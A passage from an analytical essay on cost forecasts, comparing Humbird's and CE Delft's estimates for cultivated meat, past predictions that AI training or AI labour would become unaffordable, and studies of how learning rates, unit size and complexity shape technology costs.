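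Unlike sugar, amino acids pure enough for cell culture are expensive. The medium also needs *growth factors*, proteins that signal the cells to divide. Laboratories buy them in tiny amounts, and in late 2020 the lowest price for one of them was $3.65 million a gram, according to *TEA of cultivated meat* (Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard, 2021). Sterile equipment is the other large expense. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes and animal cells only about once a day, so a few bacteria can take over a tank. A chicken's immune system fights bacteria, but a factory has to keep them out with sterilised steel, fine filters and possibly clean rooms.

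### Humbird's estimate of $37

The engineer David Humbird made the higher estimate. *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat* (Humbird, 2021) summarises a longer 2020 report that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned. Open Philanthropy also funds campaigns against factory farming, so it had no obvious reason to want a pessimistic answer.

The model plant has 24 tanks of 20,000 litres, about the largest size drug companies use for animal cells. It produces 6,800 tonnes of cells a year, in an industry that makes 100,000 tonnes. Little is public about the cells meat companies use, so Humbird relied on data from the hamster cells that drug companies use to make proteins, and assumed that the cells double every 24 hours.

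Growing cells release ammonia, which slows their growth. With ordinary cells, a batch would have to stop at 7 grams of cells per litre, far too few to be worth harvesting. Humbird therefore assumed that companies would engineer more efficient cells, which could reach 110 grams per litre. Carbon dioxide also limits how many cells a tank can hold. Operators remove it by bubbling gas through the tank, but vigorous bubbling kills animal cells because they have no rigid wall. In tanks above 20,000 litres, carbon dioxide is harder to remove, so each litre can hold fewer cells. The cheapest tank size in the model is 50,000 litres.

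The table gives the results for ordinary batches and for *perfusion*, in which fresh medium flows continuously through smaller tanks. The second column adds up to $52 because of rounding.

| Cost per kilogram of cells | Batches | Perfusion |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acids and sugar | $19 | $18 |
| Growth factors | $3 | $3 |
| Filters, power and labour | $3 | $8 |
| Plant, with maintenance and insurance | $12 | $23 |
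| Total | $37 | $51 |

Humbird thought cells would have to cost no more than about $25 a kilogram for people to eat them even occasionally. Processing, distribution and profit would raise the supermarket price to at least $50 a kilogram, so something like mince would cost as much as a premium cut.

Amino acids could become much cheaper. If producers could use soybean protein broken down with enzymes, called *hydrolysate*, the total for batches would fall to $22. But the cost of the plant would remain:

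plant cost per kilogram = yearly cost of plant / (litres of culture × kilograms of cells per litre × batches per year)

The plant costs $328 million to build. Repaying that over ten years at 7.5% interest takes about $48 million a year, and maintenance and insurance add $30 million. At an output of 6,800 tonnes a year, the total of $78 million comes to about $11.50 per kilogram. Each tank holds 16,000 litres of culture, so a batch at 110 grams per litre yields 1.76 tonnes. To reach that output, each of the 24 tanks has to complete about 160 batches a year, or one every 2.3 days.

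Building more such plants would hardly change this figure. Ammonia and carbon dioxide limit the density, carbon dioxide limits the size of the tank, and cells that double once a day leave little time between batches. Adding more than 24 tanks to a factory does not help either, because the clean rooms then grow faster than the tank volume. With another $3 for filters, power and labour, the cells would cost about $15 a kilogram even if the nutrients were free. Humbird's own curve levels off at about $16 for an industry that makes 100 million tonnes a year, equal to more than a quarter of the world's meat production.

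This cost floor applies only to stirred tanks. A chicken's body also has to remove carbon dioxide and ammonia and fight off bacteria, yet chicken meat costs about $2 per kilogram. A very different kind of bioreactor could have a lower floor, just as the likely limit on Sanger sequencing did not apply to the machines that replaced it.

### CE Delft's estimate of $6.43

Vergeer and colleagues at CE Delft, a Dutch consultancy, did their study for the Good Food Institute (GFI), which promotes alternatives to conventional meat. More than a dozen companies supplied data. At current prices, the cost ranged from $150 to $22,421 a kilogram, depending mainly on how much of certain proteins the medium needed. They then started from the lowest figure and applied improvements one at a time to estimate the cost for a plant built in 2030.

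| Assumption added | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Efficient use of medium, at low 2020 prices | $150 |
| Growth factors 1,000 times cheaper | $116 |
| Other proteins 100 times cheaper, and a fifth as much of them | $17.72 |
| Investors wait 30 years to recover their money instead of four | $8.04 |
| Production takes 25% less time | $7.16 |
| Larger cells | $6.43 |

The lowest figure in the first version of the study was $5.66, which GFI publicised in *A summary of recommended stakeholder actions* (2021). It came from a scenario that combined larger cells with more cells per litre. Vergeer and colleagues withdrew that scenario in November 2021 after finding that the combination was physically impossible in their model.

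The change in financing matters because it spreads the plant's $450 million cost over 30 years. That comes to $15 million a year, which leaves nothing for interest or profit. If investors want their money back in four years, the cells cost $13.40 a kilogram even with all the technical improvements.

Amino acids account for about half of the gap between $37 and $6.43. Vergeer and colleagues assumed that producers could use food-grade soy hydrolysate, which takes almost $16 off Humbird's estimate. Financing explains a smaller part, since the cheapest CE Delft scenario would cost about $10 on Humbird's terms of 7.5% over ten years. The remaining gap, from $22 to $10, comes mostly from cheaper upkeep, cheaper proteins, and larger cells that need less time in the tank. Clean rooms explain less than one might expect, because although only Humbird included them, both plants cost between $45,000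 and $50,000 per tonne of yearly output before the last two improvements.

GFI replied to Humbird in *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis*, citing early evidence that food-grade amino acids can work as well as pharmaceutical ones. This is a reasonable objection to the $37 figure, but it doesn't affect the $15 floor, which already assumes free nutrients. Outsiders can also check Humbird's calculation more easily than CE Delft's, which nobody can reproduce without the companies' private data, according to *Entomoculture*, a 2022 study of meat from insect cells.

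### What has happened since 2021

Producers have since found cheaper ingredients. Mosa Meat, a Dutch company, says it has found a cheap bulk replacement for albumin, the protein that contributed most to the cost of medium in CE Delft's model. The table compares recent claims taken from Friedrich (2026), *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, and AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive*.

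| Company | Cost per kilogram | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mosa Meat (beef) | About €18 | Friedrich's calculation from the company's claim of a 100,000-fold fall since 2013 |
| Wildtype (salmon) | Under $22 | Inputs only |
| Aleph Farms (beef) | $14 | Projection for a steak that also contains plant protein |

None of these figures is an audited cost from a large plant. Mosa Meat's figure is close to the $22 that Humbird calculated for a plant with cheap nutrients, so this progress is consistent with his model.

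Upside Foods, the best-funded company, began selling chicken to Californian restaurants, offices and universities in November 2026, at prices similar to those of premium organic chicken. It says its 20,000-litre tanks can make more than a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) of meat a year (Ataman 2026, *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*). In Humbird's model, two tanks of that size would produce more than this.

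Upside's price is weak evidence of what its cells cost, because the chicken also contains soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil. If cells costing $37 a kilogram made up 30% of the weight, and the other ingredients cost $4 a kilogram, the mixture would cost about $14 a kilogram. The company may also be selling at a loss to build a market.

Output is far below what companies were planning when the two studies appeared. In April 2022 Upside raised $400 million, partly to build a plant that would make tens of millions of pounds a year (FoodNavigator-USA, *‘Historic inflection point’ for cultivated meat*, 2022). It later paused plans for a large factory in Illinois, and its present capacity is at most a tenth of the original target. Its competitor GOOD Meat announced 250,000-litre tanks, five times the best size in Humbird's model. GOOD Meat has since abandoned that approach, and its much smaller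 Singapore plant, which was due to open in early 2023, never opened. A court official plans to auction the unused equipment on 15 December 2026 (Watson, *GOOD Meat's Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction*, 2026).

Two other well-funded companies, Believer Meats and Meatable, closed in December 2025. Investment in the industry fell from $989 million in 2021 to $177 million in 2023 and $55 million in 2024, then rose to $83 million in 2025, according to AgFunderNews.

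### Whether bans and missing investment are to blame

Friedrich, who founded GFI, argues that the science works and that companies have lacked money and clear rules. He quotes Zak Weston of Food System Innovations, who has reviewed cost analyses from five companies and says they show that commercial-scale plants could match the cost of conventional meat with today's cells and medium. If so, Humbird was wrong about the cost, and the industry is small for other reasons. But these are the companies' own projections, and no plant has yet confirmed them.

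Governments have made cultivated meat harder to sell. Florida and Texas ban its sale, and the European Union has not approved any. But investment had already fallen by more than 80% before Florida passed the first American ban in 2024. Companies also had places to sell. Singapore approved cultivated chicken in 2020, and one of its ministers attended the groundbreaking for GOOD Meat's plant. Regulators in the United States, Israel, Australia and New Zealand have approved products too.

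Lack of investment is a better explanation, but it is hard to separate from cost. Investors put about $2.1 billion into the industry between 2021 and 2025, enough to build six of Humbird's plants if companies had spent nothing on research or salaries. GOOD Meat's chief executive, Josh Tetrick, said in 2025 that plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars were not commercially viable and that the industry needed ones costing about $100 million (Watson). CE Delft's calculations also link investment to cost, since its lowest figures depend on investors who want no profit.

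Rising interest rates also reduced funding for start-ups of all kinds after 2021, so not every investor who stopped funding cultivated meat had concluded that it would stay expensive. No government has supported cultivated meat the way Germany supported solar power. Nobody knows how much cheaper the factories would become if companies built dozens of them.

### The verdict

Humbird's forecast that cultured meat would probably stay too expensive to displace much conventional meat has been correct so far. Upside's claimed capacity is roughly a millionth of the world's meat production, and cost is the main reason companies have not built large plants. The forecast had no deadline, so it could still turn out wrong. CE Delft's scenarios are for 2030, so it is too early to judge them.

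Cultivated versions of expensive foods could also be viable even if the forecast is correct. Steven Finn, an investor in the seafood company BlueNalu, told AgFunderNews that cultivated bluefin tuna makes sense but cultivated chicken does not unless costs fall dramatically, because ordinary chicken costs about a dollar a pound to produce "on a good day". *Preliminary Techno-Economic Assessment of Animal Cell-Based Meat*, a study from the University of California, Davis, similarly found that speciality products could be viable with existing technology, while competing with ordinary meat would require performance close to the technical limits.

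A low enough full cost per kilogram of cells, before blending, could overturn Humbird's forecast if it came from a plant that makes thousands of tonnes a year and repays its investors at a commercial rate. A cost below $25 would meet his threshold for an occasional food, and one well below $15 would show that his cost floor was too high. Companies could provide earlier evidence without revealing their finances by publishing how many grams of cells they harvest per litre. If they regularly harvested well over 110 grams per litre from tanks of 20,000 litres or more, the limits that produce the floor would be looser than Humbird thought.

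## Earlier predictions that AI itself would become unaffordable

Humbird derived a minimum cost for cultivated meat from how cells behave in a tank. Most people who predicted that AI would become unaffordable had no such physical limit to work from, so they extended a trend until it reached a sum nobody could pay. The six forecasts below date from 2018 to 2024. Three concern *training*, in which a developer adjusts a model on large amounts of data until it performs well. The other three depend on the cost of using AI to do people's work. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later user, so expensive training does not by itself make AI expensive to use.

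### When training would cost more than anyone could pay

In May 2018 researchers at OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every three and a half months. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford to keep that up:

years left = y · log10(M / S)

S is the cost of the largest experiment so far, M is the most that anyone could spend on one, and y is the number of years the cost takes to grow tenfold. Carey put S at $10 million, a rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Computing was becoming ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, which offset only a little of the growth, so y came to 1.1 to 1.4 years. (A slip in the arithmetic makes this slightly too long. The same inputs give 1.05 to 1.28 years, which would bring the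 dates below forward by up to ten months.)

| Who pays | Most they could spend | Basis | Trend ends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology company | $20 billion | Research budgets of Amazon and Google | 2022 to early 2023 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 1% of national income, as for the first atomic bombs | 2023 to 2024 |
| The US government, if new hardware made computing 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | Same | 2028 at the latest |

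Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told Congress that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing hardware. Carey called this prediction bold because private companies would run out of money before then.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), using Google's rental prices for its AI chips. The trend implied a model costing over $450 million to train by the end of 2021. At constant prices, the cost would pass that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and the national income of the United States in June 2026. Even if a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the cost would pass national income only 11 months later, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the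 latest, and perhaps already had.

Growth in the computing used to train AI had slowed by 2020. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released that year, used less than a fifth of the computing that the earlier trend projected. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later confirmed that growth had slowed at the start of the decade. Brockman's forecast was wrong, and Carey and the CSET researchers were right that the trend could not last. But the trend can't have ended because it reached Carey's $20 billion ceiling, since GPT-3 probably cost about $5 million to train.

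The trend may never have been as steep as OpenAI thought. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues measured it again with many more models in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They found that the computing used to train models had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is fourfold growth a year instead of OpenAI's elevenfold. This difference affects the forecast far more than the price of computing does. Lohn and Musser estimated that the largest model Nvidia's researchers had sketched out in 2021 would cost about $19 million to train. If the cost of training started at that figure and grew fourfold a year, it would reach America's national income in late 2031, more than five years later than they calculated.

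Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend much more on better algorithms and specific applications than on ever more computing. They advised governments to invest in researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on hardware. This part of their forecast has held up less well. Algorithms improved a great deal, but the leading companies also kept rapidly increasing their spending on computing.

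### The same calculation with 2026 spending

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending is roughly tripling each year. Brockman, testifying in a lawsuit, said OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, compared with $30 million in 2017, according to *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (2026) gives the same figure for 2026.

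The table puts these numbers into Carey's formula. It takes America's national income as $32 trillion and ignores its growth.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on computing, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Growth per year | 4x | 3x |
| Reaches Carey's $200 billion | October 2027 | October 2027 |
| Reaches US national income | 2031 | 2032 |

Both companies now spend more in a year than Carey thought any company could spend on one experiment. But their budgets also cover smaller experiments and answering customers' questions. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. If its current spending were split the same way, about $24 billion a year would go to training. A single model that took a quarter of that would cost $6 billion, less than a third of Carey's limit for a company.

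Carey's logic also applies to the new trend, which cannot continue for long either. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach roughly $145 billion in 2027 and $580 billion in 2028. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that the company's filing for a stock market listing shows about $448 billion of spending commitments due before the end of 2030. That is less than the trend implies for 2028 alone. Unless Anthropic signs contracts for several times as much, its growth will have to slow within about two years.

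### The price of fewer mistakes

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, asked what it would cost to make AI more accurate. They collected 1,058 research papers and compared each model's error rate with the computing it had used. Their main test was ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They fitted curves of this form:

computing = k · (1 / error)^a

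Here k is a constant and a sets how steeply the computing requirement rises as the error falls. Statistical theory suggested that a could be as low as 4, in which case halving the error takes 16 times as much computing. In practice, counting the calculations each model performed gave a value of about 9 for a, and estimating the work its hardware did in training gave about 14. If a is 14, halving the error takes more than 16,000 times as much computing.

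| Test | Error in 2020 | Target | Projected training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (naming what a photo shows) | 11.5% | 5% | $100 billion |
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 1% | $100 billion billion |
| COCO (finding objects in a photo) | 46.7% | 30% | $1,000 trillion |

The models of 2020 cost around $1 million each. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay the projected sums. They concluded that deep learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI, could not reach these targets "along current trends" and would need to become much more efficient.

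The projections depended so heavily on the choice of curve that they were not a useful guide to cost. A different curve fitted the past results about equally well, but gave a cost for 5% error on ImageNet that was 100 million times higher.

The paper set no deadline, but if earlier gains had continued, the ImageNet error would have fallen to 5% in about 2025. The best published results had reached only about 9% by 2023, and progress then nearly stopped. Progress was better in object detection, where Zhuofan Zong and colleagues reported a COCO error of 34% in 2023. On the 2020 curve, that result should have cost about $3 trillion. Nobody spent anything close to that on an object detector, so the curve was far too steep.

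### Vision work that was not worth automating

Neil Thompson, who led the 2020 paper, also worked on the next forecast, *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024). It covers jobs that involve looking at things, such as checking products for defects. Svanberg and colleagues estimated how accurate a system would have to be, what a system that accurate would cost to build and run, and whether this was less than the wages it would save. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether AI could do a task.

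One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to develop. A chain of a thousand such bakeries could save $14 million a year with the same software.

Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would be cost-effective for only about 23% of the wages that American businesses spend on vision tasks. Thompson said in MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact* that this pointed to "a more gradual integration of AI into various sectors" than many people expected. The team calculated that even if the cost of a system halved every year, machines would not be the cheaper option for half of vision tasks until 2026. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the team predicted that companies would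 first quickly automate the tasks where it already saved money, and that progress would then slow until costs fell or someone found a new business model.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the 23% figure in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024) to predict how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years:

gain = share of work AI can affect × share worth automating × average cost saving

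Multiplying 20%, 23% and 14.4% puts the total gain over the decade at only 0.66%. If all the affected work were worth automating, rather than 23% of it, the gain would be 2.9%.

The 23% figure probably doesn't apply to most of that work. Acemoglu was writing about AI in general, including language models, while Svanberg and colleagues' result came from systems that a company trains for one task, so a small bakery has to pay a large fixed cost. A general-purpose model that accepts photographs has already been trained, and its developer spreads the cost over millions of customers. The bakery would then need only a camera and a service that together cost less than $39 a day. This is the kind of new business model that the Brookings article allowed for.

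The 23% figure measured conditions at the time, so later events can't refute it. The prediction of a slow second phase remains undecided, and someone would have to repeat the study at 2026 prices to settle it. Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034.

### Human-level work for $25 an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made the forecast most like the ones people now make about advanced AI. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose judges put the odds of such AI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, so the scepticism came partly from within the industry. They estimated the odds that AI would do most human work at or below human cost by 2043 by multiplying the odds of ten necessary steps. One step was that running the AI would cost less than $25 per human-equivalent hour. They gave this a 16% chance, assuming that researchers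 had already found the right algorithms and a way for AI to learn faster than people.

They estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. They thought that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. Hardware would then still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient, so human-level AI would be affordable only if it needed about a thousandth of the brain's operations. They were very unsure how many it would need, and gave 80% odds that the number was within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. A bell curve with that spread on a logarithmic scale puts about 17% of the probability below a thousandth of the brain's number, close to their 16%.

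The answer therefore depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. Carey had cited a collection of estimates ranging from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, with a median of 10^18. Centring the bell curve on that median, with everything else unchanged, raises the odds from 17% to about 44%.

Today's language models write software and answer expert questions with far fewer operations than even the median estimate. This suggests the brain is a poor guide to how much computing some skilled work needs. But the forecast concerns AI that can do most human work, including physical jobs, and the remaining tasks may need more computing than the ones AI does now. The forecast is undecided until 2043.

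Cost was also only part of their case. The ten steps together had a probability of 0.4%. Even if the AI cost nothing to run, the other nine would give only 2.5%, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that cheap robots would arrive and that chip production would grow fast enough, and thought wars or regulation might intervene. Rejecting their cost estimate therefore doesn't refute their conclusion.

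### Where the forecasts went wrong

The verdicts below use the same categories as those for the other technologies, although the first three forecasts are about growth in computing or accuracy rather than use.

| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Carey: companies and governments cannot keep up the 2018 trend | 2022 to 2028 | Correct for another reason |
| Lohn and Musser: the trend breaks soon | By early 2025 | Correct |
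| Thompson and colleagues: 5% error on ImageNet is out of reach on current trends | No date | Correct for another reason |
| Svanberg and colleagues: automation of vision work slows after a first wave | No date | Undecided |
| Acemoglu: AI raises productivity by at most 0.66% | 2034 | Undecided |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: 16% chance of human-level work for under $25 an hour | 2043 | Undecided |

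Lohn and Musser deserve only modest credit, because the trend had begun to break before they published. But they named engineering difficulties and chip shortages as causes alongside cost, whereas Carey relied on a ceiling that nobody came near.

Thompson and colleagues' cost projections left out improvements in efficiency. Their data suggested that three years of better algorithms helped as much as a tenfold increase in computing. If that continued from mid-2020 to the end of 2026, the projected cost of reaching 5% error on ImageNet would fall from $100 billion to about $740 million. Coyle and Hampton found that GPU computing also became about 17% cheaper each year between 2015 and 2022, and including that rate of decline would lower the cost to around $220 million. Anthropic now spends that much on computing in two days. Thompson and colleagues left these gains out because they weren't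 sure that better algorithms helped the most advanced models as much as older ones. They also said their figures showed how much efficiency would have to improve. But readers who took $100 billion as a forecast were off by a factor of several hundred.

Carey made a different mistake by underestimating what investors and customers would pay. Carey based the $20 billion ceiling on what the largest technology companies already spent on research. IBM's planners had reasoned similarly when they decided that no computer could rent for more than $1,000 a month. The value buyers expected from the product would have been a better guide. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom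 backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's computing costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. On revenue of $17 billion, that is $9.9 billion, which agrees with You's estimate.

Anthropic's customers therefore paid the company more than its computing cost, yet it still lost $23.3 billion that quarter. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing, but given these figures, most of it must have come from other expenses or accounting charges.

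It is uncertain how much more investors will put into AI. Campbell Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's plans that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026) shows that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their businesses by the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would depend more on borrowing. Total investment in AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that a sharp acceleration from there would require dramatic changes in the economy. Carey made the same argument but set the ceiling too low.

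Some forecasters also chose targets that stopped mattering. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet's test set are wrong, according to a 2021 study by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, so a model with a 5% error rate would have to reproduce some of the mistakes. Researchers had little reason to spend even $220 million to reach that rate, and most moved on to models that handle both images and text. The ImageNet forecast therefore counts as correct, but for a reason other than cost.

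Lohn and Musser had a similar problem with GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. They defined it as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 and estimated it would cost about $200 million to train. Two months later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large and that smaller ones trained on more data would do better. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model had cost more than $100 million. The cost estimate was therefore reasonable, even though size had become a poor measure of what a model could do.

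## What separated the correct forecasts from the failed ones

The table below compares the main forecasts from all eight groups to show which mistakes recurred and what the successful forecasters had in common. The last column shows whether the obstacle was the cost of making the product or sellers charging far more than that cost.

| Forecast | Score | Size of unit | Cost floor | Rival product | Obstacle |
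|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Treasury, 1962: Concorde cannot pay its way | Correct | A 100-seat aircraft | High, because of drag and weight | Subsonic jets | Unit cost |
| Suits, about 1950: nuclear power stays dearer than coal power | Correct worldwide so far, failed in France and South Korea | A reactor | None known near today's cost | Coal, later gas and solar | Unit cost |
| Lidsky, 1983: nobody will want a fusion plant | Undecided | A power plant | Probably high if it makes steam | Fission, gas and solar | Unit cost |
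| Curtright's survey, 2007: panels stay too expensive for bulk power | Failed | A panel | Far below the 2007 price | Fossil, wind and nuclear power | Both |
| US research council, 2009: battery packs get only a third cheaper by 2020 | Failed | A cell | Far below the 2009 cost | Petrol engines | Unit cost |
| Hartree, about 1950: three computers are enough for Britain | Failed | A room-sized machine | Far below the 1950 cost | People with desk calculators | Unit cost |
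| Jelinek, 2009: chips finer than about 18nm never pay | Failed | A chip | Not reached by 2014 | Older chips | Unit cost |
| Baltimore, mid-1980s: one human genome takes 100 years | Failed for research | A DNA fragment | High for the old method only | None | Unit cost |
| Wood and others, 2000: Africa cannot afford HIV treatment | Failed | A pill | Ingredients, far below the price | None for patients | Price |
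| Humbird, 2021: cultivated meat displaces little ordinary meat | Correct so far | A factory with 24 tanks | About $15 a kilogram | Ordinary meat | Unit cost |
| Carey, 2018: nobody can keep up the growth in AI training | Correct for another reason | A training run | None known | Smaller models | Unit cost |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023: human-level AI probably costs over $25 an hour | Undecided | An hour of work | Unknown | Human workers | Unit cost |

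Eight of these forecasts have a fairly clear outcome. Six failed, and the two about Concorde and cultivated meat have been correct. In both correct cases, the unit is large, the minimum cost is high, and people can buy a cheap alternative. Because these features occur together, the table alone can't show which of them matters. Studies of dozens of other technologies help separate their effects.

### How well past costs predict future ones

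A forecaster could ignore all these features and simply extend the past trend. Nagy and colleagues tested this approach by *hindcasting*, which means fitting a rule to a technology's data up to some past year, forecasting the later costs and comparing them with what happened. The six rules they tried on 62 technologies included the experience curve, a steady yearly decline, and a rule in which cost depends only on the current year's output, as it would if economies of scale explained everything. The experience curve did best by a small margin. A rule that combined time with cumulative production matched past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

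Errors grew quickly the further ahead the forecast was. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond worked out why the range widens. If we measure the error as a difference in the logarithm of cost, its expected square is

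K² · (τ + τ²/m)

K is the size of the random changes in cost from one year to the next, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of yearly changes in the past data. The τ inside the brackets accounts for random shocks, which add up over time, and τ²/m accounts for uncertainty about the trend, which is hard to estimate from a short record. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the typical error is 10K with five years of data and 5.7K with 33 years. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because years when costs fall unusually fast tend to follow one another.

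Their 2015 forecast for solar panels allowed for this. It started from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013. For 2026, the same method gives a median of $0.22 in 2013 dollars and a 95% range from about $0.04 to $1.21. The Chinese export price in July 2026 was about $0.08 in 2013 dollars, well below the median but inside the range. However, a range in which the highest price is 30 times the lowest gives little support to a claim that a technology will, or won't, become affordable.

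More information about production does not narrow the range of cost forecasts much. When Lafond and colleagues tested forecasting methods on past data for 51 technologies, they gave the experience curve the true figures for future output, which no real forecaster would have. Its forecasts were still only slightly better than those that assumed costs would fall at a steady yearly rate.

Bill Gates once called exponential improvement rare outside information technology. Nagy and colleagues found it in products as ordinary as beer, but at much slower rates. The averages below are converted from logarithmic rates in Farmer and Lafond's data and cover different periods.

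| Technology | Average yearly change in cost |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% |
| Hard disks | −44% |
| Transistors | −39% |
| Solar panels | −10% |
| Danish wind turbines | −4% |
| Petrol | About 0% |
| American nuclear power | +14% |

Forecasters do much better when a fast trend is already visible. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, against less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to the cost of computing and communication, which was already falling steadily in 1967. These forecasts were optimistic, unlike predictions that a technology would stay too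 expensive. Someone who had doubted every item outside computing and communication would have been right more often than not, though not always because of cost.

Expert forecasts aren't reliably more accurate than extrapolations of past trends. Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) tested expert surveys and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies against actual 2019 costs. The statistical forecasts were closer on average, but both methods underestimated progress in nearly every case. Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

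### Small units and large ones

Manufacturers of a small product can change the design often and scrap a bad version cheaply. *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) tested whether this makes costs fall faster. It compared published learning rates for 41 energy technologies, from household appliances to dams, with the power of one unit. The learning rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in unit power.

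| Size of one unit | Learning rate on the fitted line |
|---|---|
| Under 10 kilowatts | Over 17% |
| 10 kilowatts to 100 megawatts | 11% to 17% |
| Over 100 megawatts | Under 11% |

A one-gigawatt reactor is 2.5 million times the size of a 400-watt solar panel, so the line implies a gap of nearly 10 percentage points in their learning rates. If two technologies start at the same cost and the total capacity of each grows a millionfold, one whose cost falls 11% with each doubling of capacity ends up more than four times as expensive as one whose cost falls 17%.

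But size accounted for only 22% of the variation in learning rates, which ranged from −2% to 39%. The home appliances in the sample were the smallest products and had the highest rates, so the pattern may partly reflect product type rather than size. Sweerts and colleagues warn that the published rates are based on different methods and may not be comparable.

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, found a similar link with learning. They also found that technologies with a lower cost per unit took less time to grow from 1% to 50% of their market, though unit cost again explained only 22% of the variation. Across 350 electricity projects, the risk of a cost overrun rose with size for dams, nuclear plants and other thermal plants, but fell with size for wind and solar farms. A large solar farm is a collection of small panels, so its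 builders don't face the problems of building one large machine.

Their exceptions matter as much as the trend. Cars are fairly small but spread very slowly, because they needed roads and a different way of organising towns. Nuclear power had a negative learning rate but still spread in some countries with strong government support. No small technology can replace large airliners on long-haul flights. Making units bigger can also save money. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that larger plants explain almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. Healey found that removing this effect of size substantially lowers the learning rates of several energy technologies, so part of their apparent learning comes from building bigger units.

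In the table of forecasts, panels, battery cells, chips and DNA fragments fit the pattern well. Early computers don't, since each filled a room, yet IBM sold far more than it expected. HIV pills fit only by coincidence, because their price fell mainly through competition rather than learning. It is also easy to choose the unit after the fact. A chip is tiny, but the factory that makes it costs billions, and Jelinek's mistake was to focus on the factory. Animal cells are smaller than any chip, yet cultivated meat appears in the table as a factory.

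### Complexity and custom design

A large machine usually has many parts that depend on each other, so complexity might be what really slows learning. James McNerney and three colleagues published a model of this in 2011. Engineers choose a part at random and try a new version of it. Changing one part forces them to change the others that interact with it, and they keep the new set only if it costs less in total. Say each change affects d parts, including the one they chose. In the simplest version, once each part costs c, the chance that a random new set is cheaper is roughly proportional to c^d. The number of attempts needed for a further improvement therefore grows as 1/c^d. If attempts rise in step with production, cost follows an experience curve with

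b = 1/d

The learning rate is 50% when the parts are independent (d = 1), 21% when d is 3, and 7% when d is 10.

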